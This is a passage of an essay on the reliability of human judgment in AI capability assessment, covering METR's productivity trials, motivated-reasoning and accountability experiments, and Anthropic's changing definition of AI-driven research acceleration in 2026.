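METR warned that these figures were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR believed that most of the distortion understated the benefits of AI, and that developers were probably getting more help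 from it in early 2026 than a year before.

It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 2025 slowdown against today's much stronger models. The second trial was a poor test of whether people have become better at judging AI's benefit, because the developers who thought most highly of AI were the least willing to work without it.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the typical answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People can save a lot of time on things that hardly matter, such as an interactive chart they would otherwise have skipped. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

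METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively thinks their reports were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected or may do different work. If METR is right, people can learn from errors measured in others.

A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. AI companies could run similar trials and have their staff guess the results beforehand. A few rounds would show how accurate the guesses are and give staff feedback that their daily work does not provide.

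Activity counts are a weaker substitute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports researchers' own views alongside measures such as lines of code changed and experiments run. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but the tasks took longer.

AI's effect on a whole company's research speed is even harder to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and that METR's estimates of how fast models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. An employee who tries to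 learn from the company's overall progress therefore gets slow, ambiguous feedback.

### Faults that nobody had thought to test for

These experiments do not measure one strength of hands-on testing, which is that a person using a model can follow up anything that looks strange. A fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but when researchers asked them about particular babies, a range of signs emerged. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training program.

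AI developers could interview testers in the same way, starting from particular conversations. But the nurses soon learned from a blood test or the baby's condition whether they were right, an advantage many AI testers lack.

There is some evidence that practical work reveals weaknesses that benchmark scores don't. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that top its index of benchmark scores. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits the Anthropic staff's complaint in February that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste". METR also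 relied on human judgment, but its staff had less stake in the answer than Anthropic's.

A tester who finds a fault can show colleagues the transcript, but when the tester finds nothing, colleagues have to trust that his or her intuition would have caught a fault if there were one. The conclusion that a model is not close to replacing researchers depends on this kind of trust, and the 2025 trial is a reason to be careful with it.

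Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, which uses experts' knowledge without relying on their confidence. Team members imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. This is meant to bring out doubts that people stop voicing once their organization has committed to a plan. Before releasing a model, staff could imagine that it had caused serious harm and write down why, and testers could then look for those causes. Nobody would have to estimate how likely the harm was, which is the judgment their experience has least prepared them to make.

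## Commercial incentives and borderline capability calls

People who assess a model for the company that built it usually have a stake in the answer. If they find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, the company may have to add safeguards, delay the launch or lose customers, and many employees own shares in the company. Most would probably refuse to report something they knew to be false, but psychologists have found that people can sincerely come to believe what suits them.

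### Experiments on convenient conclusions

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that might persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that they would have searched differently if they had wanted another answer. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's caffeine consumption made no such difference.

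If Kunda is right, evidence limits wishful thinking, but less so when the question is vague. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg tested this in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989). Students rated themselves well above their peers on vague traits such as "sophisticated" and showed much less of this bias on specific ones such as "neat". Their ratings fell when the researchers gave them fewer criteria to choose from. A capability threshold worded as "significantly help" or "dramatic acceleration" gives evaluators the same sort of choice over criteria.

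Small incentives can be enough to bias people's judgment. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein describe a series of mock trials in which pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a real traffic accident. An injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement with a few dollars of real money at stake. Before bargaining, each predicted what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, and earned a bonus for a close guess. The motorcyclists' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the drivers', and their ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 higher. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were less likely to settle.

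Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, studied people paid to be neutral. Volunteers valued a fictional company that was for sale, acting as the buyer, the seller or an auditor for one of them. The auditors also gave private estimates and were rewarded for coming close to the valuation of impartial experts. The seller's auditors still gave higher estimates than the buyer's, by about 30% according to *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), an earlier article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore about the research. Because the gap persisted in private, the auditors had probably come to believe the numbers that favored their clients.

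The same article reports a study in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. On average, they were 30% more likely to accept a company's accounts if they imagined being hired by that company rather than by a firm doing business with it.

The most realistic of these experiments is *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013). The researchers trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists on two standard measures of offender risk, then paid 108 of them to score the same four case files. Each met briefly with a lawyer and believed that either the prosecution or the defense had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. On a psychopathy checklist, which requires judging traits such as lack of remorse, the gap reached 0.85 standard deviations.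 With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time. The gaps were smaller on the other measure, which mostly counts facts such as previous convictions.

None of these experiments involved an AI company, so they don't show how large the effect would be in one. Employees have a stronger and longer attachment to their employer than an expert has to a lawyer they met that morning. But some employees joined because they worry about AI, and all of them would suffer if a dangerous release went wrong. In the experiments, a side's influence was greatest where the scoring left the most to judgment, which suggests that a developer's interests would matter most when a model is close to a loosely worded threshold.

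### How Anthropic defined a doubling of progress

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether AI was doubling the pace of AI progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions:

- The company observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is faster, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three model generations.
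- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years would produce an 81-fold increase, which a company moving at double speed would achieve in one year.

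Anthropic had changed this definition twice since February. The first version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers could not tell whether that meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified progress, which is harder to double because twice as much work does not necessarily yield twice the results. Anthropic called the change minor on its website, but wrote in the policy's changelog that it involved "some substantive changes".

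In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without AI. In July, Anthropic added a comparison with the fastest past rate. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to half its old pace because ideas were getting harder to find, but AI kept it at the old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, which could meet the April threshold but not the July one, since progress would be no faster than before. The July version also refers to a trend that "seems likely to" lead to greater acceleration, rather than one that "could".

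Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may simply continue. This reason is coherent, but a reader who worries about how much research people still control might prefer the April version, because AI could be doing half the work while the overall pace looked normal. The change took effect one week before July 15, the cutoff date for the next risk report's coverage of the company's models.

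The threshold is meant to match the policy's definition of a "highly capable" model, and crossing it has consequences for Anthropic. If the company has clear evidence that it alone is about to have such a model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also plans extra security, logging of all critical development work, and outside review of its risk reports. A company competing to release models therefore has an obvious reason to hope that its model has not crossed the threshold.

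Investors may hope for the opposite. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as the core business plan in Anthropic's share prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

### What Anthropic said in August

According to the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's products.

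The report also covered full replacement of the research staff, which would meet the threshold by itself. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5 but well short of the company's 85% mark. METR had asked in May for an explicit argument about fields other than AI. In August Anthropic looked at several, including energy, robotics and biotechnology, but some of its evidence was thin. According to Mowshowitz, the 10% speedup figure for robotics came from one interviewee.

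Anthropic described the factor of two as a possible early warning. It was most concerned about effective scale increasing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. At the policy's baseline of ninefold growth a year, that would be roughly three to ten years of progress in one. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a company has crossed the threshold and that the immediate risk is low.

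METR, which had read the private version of the risk report, came close to that position on the July models in its November review. It called the risk low and said that crossing the threshold was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports how the private version differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

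METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but the complaint is fair because a reader who sees only "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably imagine 1.3.

### Five statements in four months

By November the company was describing its position differently to different audiences. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which stated early that month that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

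| 2026 | Document | Position on the factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Not yet reached |
| August | Risk report, private version | Estimate just below two, plausibly exceeded |
| Early November | Share prospectus | May meet the threshold imminently |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, but uncertain |
| November 10 | Statement to securities regulators | Met, based on expected future models |

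Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in her own name, and she did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic or see the unredacted report. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the current speedup to AI. Together, these findings seem to satisfy both conditions.

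Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labor and computing matter equally, their labor must speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. The figure rises to perhaps ten as the easy ideas run out. Cotra noted that this was close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is suggestive but weak because, according to Brinsa, the staff's figure came from informal emoji polls, and people's estimates of their own speedup have been badly wrong before.

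Her conclusion also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch. The July policy sets the threshold at double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic achieved without much help from AI. If an earlier period was faster, a true doubling of METR's baseline could still fall short of that threshold.

Mowshowitz was blunter about the decision on Mythos 5.2. He headed that part of his review "We Are Being Gaslit Here" and pointed out that METR's estimate was only days old. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he traced the rise in published estimates from at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. METR's figure of about 1.9 included models Anthropic had not released. By that measure, the public figures in the autumn were lower than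 the one Anthropic had given METR privately in August, although they may not measure exactly the same thing.

Mowshowitz had predicted something like this in his review of the August report. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected developers to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepted that rules sometimes need loosening, but wanted a much higher bar for changing one in response to an imminent event.

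Anthropic had reasons for its caution. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Its staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and Anthropic's private estimate was more likely too high than too low. The policy also requires judging whether the trend will lead to further acceleration, which past data cannot settle. McCandlish is a co-founder, so his wealth presumably depends on the company's success, though the same is true of anyone senior enough to have seen all the evidence.

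### Bias or honest uncertainty

A neutral assessor could also have decided that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. With that much uncertainty, disinterested experts would probably have disagreed, and some would have changed their minds between August and November as new models arrived. Neither the decision nor the shifting statements show that Anthropic's interests affected its judgment.

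The difference between the two August reports is harder to attribute to uncertainty, because the public version left the uncertainty out. Anthropic had to protect trade secrets, and METR says the company described its redactions in METR's separate report on acceleration as protecting information that could help other developers speed up. But including "roughly two" would not have revealed any methods. The shorter wording could still be the ordinary result of summarizing a long argument. People who shorten a text for a reassuring report may be quicker to drop the sentence that complicates it, the kind of selection Kunda described, and may not realize they are doing it.

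The direction of the rule changes is another possible sign. In 2026 Anthropic made the warning level in its virus-protocol trial harder to reach, then did the same to the research threshold in April and July. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all go in this direction one time in eight, which is not very surprising. The May revision of the threshold for novel weapons was mixed, because it narrowed the kind of help that counts but lowered the required damage from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

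Rules can also loosen over time without any commercial motive. An overly broad threshold is easy to notice because harmless models cross it, but nobody discovers that a threshold is too narrow until a dangerous model has stayed below it. A developer that fixed every flaw it noticed would therefore mostly raise its thresholds. This makes the pattern poor evidence of motive, but the result is just as risky, because the remaining flaws are more likely to be the ones that let dangerous models through.

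Some of Anthropic's actions suggest that self-interest alone does not explain its behavior. It gave METR the private report and let METR publish a conclusion less favorable than Anthropic's. It then told securities regulators that it had met the threshold. That statement partly served Anthropic's interests, since companies that mislead investors can be sued, and rapid progress is part of what Anthropic is selling.

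Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by specifying how sure it had to be. The policy's test is whether the company "observes or expects" a doubling, but it gives no probability. Anthropic's private estimate implied a somewhat less than even chance that it had passed a factor of two. That would almost certainly meet a 20% threshold, but not a requirement that a doubling be more likely than not. The lower threshold makes more sense for what Anthropic itself calls an early warning, for the reason Mowshowitz gave when he objected to the 50% threshold in the February survey.

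### Less time to test

Competition can also leave less time for an assessment. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported a broader cut in testing time in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly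 by automating tests.

Both accounts rely largely on anonymous sources. A shorter test period also does not always mean less testing, because automated tests can do in an hour what once took people weeks. But specialists who probe a model by hand cannot speed up this way, so a developer that is short of time is likely to lose the slow, exploratory work first, while still having its staff's early impressions.

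Anthropic has also said that haste harmed its tests. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It finished the latest round three days late and said the delay had improved the results. A longer interval gives testers more time but lets more progress go unexamined between assessments.

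By 2026, the tightest deadline for reviewing a model came before staff began using it widely. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's review at that stage is much shorter than the one before public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people, who rely mainly on evidence from older versions of the model. Anthropic cites practical necessity, and some review before internal use is better than none. But if the danger is that AI speeds up the company's own research, that danger begins with internal use.

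The reports give little information about what testers had to leave out. For each model, a developer could publish the planned and actual test periods and the tests it shortened or dropped. If the periods shrank mainly before major launches, outsiders could see the effect of competition without guessing at anyone's motives.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

People are less able to adjust a standard to suit a preference if they have to choose it before they know whom it will favor. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for police chief, one with street experience and the other with formal education. Participants tended to call education more important when the man had it. When other participants had to rate the importance of the criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the preference for the man disappeared.

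Medical researchers have tried the same safeguard on a larger scale. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit. Afterward, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things also changed, including the treatments available for comparison, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

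Setting criteria in advance does little if nobody checks that they were followed. The COMPare project compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes specified. AI developers that change a threshold could assess the next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. For the July models, that would have shown whether the change to the research threshold affected the result.

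Hiding which side people are on also works fairly well. In a later version of the mock trial, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues did not tell half of the pairs their roles until they had read the evidence. The gap between these pairs' predictions was $6,936, compared with $18,555 for pairs who knew their roles from the start, and 6% failed to settle, compared with 28%. The bias apparently arose more while people read the evidence than afterward. Employees of an AI company already know which side they are on, but outside specialists could grade transcripts without knowing which developer made the model or what score would trigger a safeguard. This would be imperfect, since experienced users can often recognize a model by its style.

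Warning people about the bias did not help in the mock trials, because they expected to find it only in their opponents. But asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Disclosing a conflict of interest can make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when they had to disclose how they were paid.

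The strongest test of changing who pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

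METR's work at Anthropic had some of these features. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyze data. But Anthropic decided whether to give METR access, and even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to avoid offending the company if it hopes to be invited back. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, which brings the arrangement a little closer to the one in Gujarat. According to Mowshowitz, however, the prospectus shows that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

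## Experiments on how having to explain a judgment changes it

Developers can ask testers to write down the reasons for a verdict so that other people can check them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people know their own reasons and whether stating them changes the verdict. Explaining made judgments worse in some experiments and better in others, and in a few it made no difference. The effect depends largely on what people have to explain, when they explain it, and who will read the explanation.

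### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot say what influenced them. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people favored the one on the far right by almost four to one. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered.

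Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked to explain a choice look for a plausible cause instead of recalling how they decided. Their explanation is right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. A tester might therefore sincerely blame a model's invented citations for a bad impression that came from its tone.

People can also misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which participants wrote an essay against their own position and came to agree more with the opposing view. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion. An employee who grows more pessimistic about a model in a follow-up conversation, as some Anthropic staff did in February, could likewise feel that he had meant this all along. The company therefore needs to keep a record of his first answer.

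*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have responded to hints about what the researchers expected. These objections weaken the general claim that people have no access to their own reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that reported reasons are sometimes correct. But even occasional errors affect how a reviewer should read a tester's report, because a verdict may be sound even if the stated reason is wrong, and a convincing reason may have played no part in the verdict.

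### Jam, posters and wine

Giving reasons can also change the judgment. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports the best-known demonstration, in which 49 students tasted strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some of the students analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

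In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some gave reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that giving reasons can draw attention to criteria that don't matter much, while rating many attributes tends to even out people's opinions, so that good and bad options look more alike. If a developer gives testers a form with 40 items to rate, this second effect might make an odd model look average.

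Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of whether someone has judged jam correctly, since people can reasonably have different tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured satisfaction instead, which is a better test of personal choices. They let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their preferences were less satisfied with their poster a few weeks later.

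Explaining a judgment seems to disrupt it less when people know the subject. *The Disruptive Effects of Explaining Attitudes* (Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, 1989) found that explaining mostly disrupted the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996), people tasted a wine and later tried to recognize it. Describing the wine in between made regular drinkers without training worse at recognizing it, apparently because they could taste more than they could describe. It did not impair recognition in people who seldom drank wine or people trained in wine tasting.

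Many AI testers may be in the same position as those drinkers. They have years of experience with models but no agreed vocabulary for, say, the different ways a model can sound insincere. If the comparison holds, a developer could reduce the harm by training testers on a shared set of terms, each with example transcripts.

### A face in a lineup

The study that raised the most concern about written descriptions was on eyewitnesses. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. The psychologists called this effect verbal overshadowing.

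Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the work on a much larger scale in their *Registered Replication Report*. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance and used the original 44-second video. The organizers meant participants to do a crossword puzzle for 20 minutes and then describe the robber, but their instructions mistakenly had participants describe him immediately and do the puzzle afterward. After one laboratory noticed the error, the organizers decided to add a second round in the intended order, before anyone had analyzed the first.

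| Order of tasks after the video | Laboratories | Original effect on correct identifications | Effect in the replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, puzzle, lineup | 31 | −22 points | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| Puzzle, description, lineup | 22 | −25 points | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) |

The harm was about four times as large when people waited before describing the robber and then went straight to the lineup. In the first round, no single laboratory's result could rule out an effect of zero, and the small effect was clear only when the results were combined. A developer running a similar experiment with a dozen testers would almost certainly learn nothing from it.

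Changing the order altered both the delay between the video and the description and the delay between the description and the lineup, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell which delay mattered. Testers can guard against both possibilities by taking notes while they use the model and not describing it from memory just before they rate it.

It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory. When people who had written a description made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say the robber was absent rather than pick the wrong man. They may just have become more cautious about choosing anyone. The robber was in every lineup, so caution could only lower their scores. In an AI assessment, the same caution might lead testers to report that they had found nothing wrong, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

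Faces, Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge, are an extreme case of something people can recognize but struggle to describe. Judging whether a model "feels" slightly off may be fairly similar to recognizing a face. Judging its code is less similar, since programmers are used to discussing code and can point to the faulty line. Verbal overshadowing should therefore be a bigger problem for judgments of tone than for judgments of code, although the experiments tested neither.

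### Thinking aloud

Other psychologists, including Ericsson and Simon, have defended some kinds of verbal report. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) distinguished between saying thoughts aloud as they come and explaining them. A tester who thinks aloud might say that the model has apologized again and that she will try a harder question. If someone asks her why she considers the model evasive, she has to produce an argument she may not have had in mind, and working it out can change what she does next.

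Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this distinction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did a task (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining their thoughts improved their performance on average. People tended to take longer with either kind of report.

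This improvement may differ from the findings on jam and faces because the tasks were different. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis used problems that people can solve by reasoning, where having to explain a step may expose a mistake in it. People can't recognize a face by reasoning. AI assessment involves both kinds of task. Explaining should help a specialist check whether a laboratory protocol would work, but it is more likely to interfere with a general impression of a model's character.

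A recording of a tester thinking aloud preserves what they noticed at the time, before they knew the company's decision, and a reviewer could compare it with the reasons in the final report. It is a poor substitute for a risk argument, because it is long and full of half-finished thoughts.

Asking for explanations sometimes changes very little. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as their legs and wings. Some had to justify 20 of their 250 training judgments, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. The researchers had suspected that this would make people rely less on remembered examples and more on rules, which would hurt them on one of the two tasks. Across two experiments with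 254 people, the justifications affected neither accuracy nor strategy, and only made people less confident in the judgments they had just justified.

The participants also learned the right answer after every training judgment, which could have kept them accurate whatever they wrote. AI testers rarely get such feedback. The random selection is still worth copying. A developer could collect a quick rating of every session and then ask for full reasons for a random one in ten. Testers would not know in advance which ratings they would have to defend, and they would write much less than if they had to explain every one.

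### Answering to someone

Employees usually write their reasons for a reader who has power over them. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) that it almost always influences decisions but does not always improve them.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, they have to learn that they will be held accountable for it. They must not know what the audience thinks, and they should believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reach their conclusion than about what it is. People tend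 to adopt the audience's opinion when they know it, and to defend their own position if they have already committed to it.

Most of this pattern appears in a single experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). The researchers asked 325 people for their views on four issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterward. Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 on how far they recognized and connected different sides of the issue.

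| Expected audience | Complexity when thoughts came first | Complexity when the position came first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown politics | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they wrote their thoughts first and did not know the audience's politics. The table is only indirect evidence about the quality of judgment, because all the scores are low and complex thinking is not always accurate.

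The order also affected conformity. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, people who wrote their thoughts first scored 5.49 if they expected a liberal audience and 4.37 if they expected a conservative one. When people stated their position first, the scores were almost the same (4.71 and 4.67). Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift toward the audience in either order. They concluded that participants had changed their views by thinking through the audience's perspective, which takes time.

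Testers who rate an AI model before giving reasons are less likely to adjust the rating to please the reader, but their reasons are more likely to be one-sided. Giving reasons first may lead them to think more broadly, provided that they don't know what the reader wants. Since employees of an AI company usually know which answer would suit it, recording their rating first seems safer. Reviewers should then read the reasons as a case for that rating, not as an account of how the tester reached it.

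Anonymity may ease the dilemma. Anonymous participants who stated a position first wrote thoughts about as complex as those of anonymous participants who wrote their thoughts before stating a position. A company could have an outsider hold testers' first ratings, keep them from managers, and let testers revise them freely. The testers might then give more balanced reasons because they would have no public position to defend. The company could still compare the first and revised ratings later.

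*Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) found that professionals conform too. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability could lead account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies to emphasize information acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. If AI companies are similar, a safety researcher and a product manager who must both justify a verdict could end up further apart, because each argues the way their own department expects.

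Conformity can also reduce accuracy, which the political experiment could not measure. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance appraisal, reports a study of 191 raters. Those who expected to answer to a supervisor whose opinion they knew moved toward that opinion, and their ratings became less accurate. A manager who wants an independent rating of a model should therefore not share an opinion until everyone has answered.

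### Answering for the method or the result

Companies can hold people accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it turns out to be right (outcome accountability). In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked participants to judge other people's attitudes. Those held accountable for their method gave probabilities that matched reality better, though they also paid more attention to irrelevant information. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, who already wants a hit and isn't told how to get one.

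Most laboratory studies have favored process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) give reasons for caution in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Participants usually don't know which methods the evaluators consider good, so they try to make their reasoning defensible to anyone. Employees generally do know, and they can follow the approved steps whether or not the steps work. Many experiments also promised an interview to people who had to explain their method, while people judged on results often received only a bonus. The interview may have made participants feel respected, which could account for some of the benefit attributed to process accountability.

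In a longer experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found the opposite of the usual result. They studied 1,850 volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test, with up to 137 questions each. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both equally, and gave everyone in these groups the same training. Scores for method depended partly on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and partly on how useful other forecasters found the written reasons.

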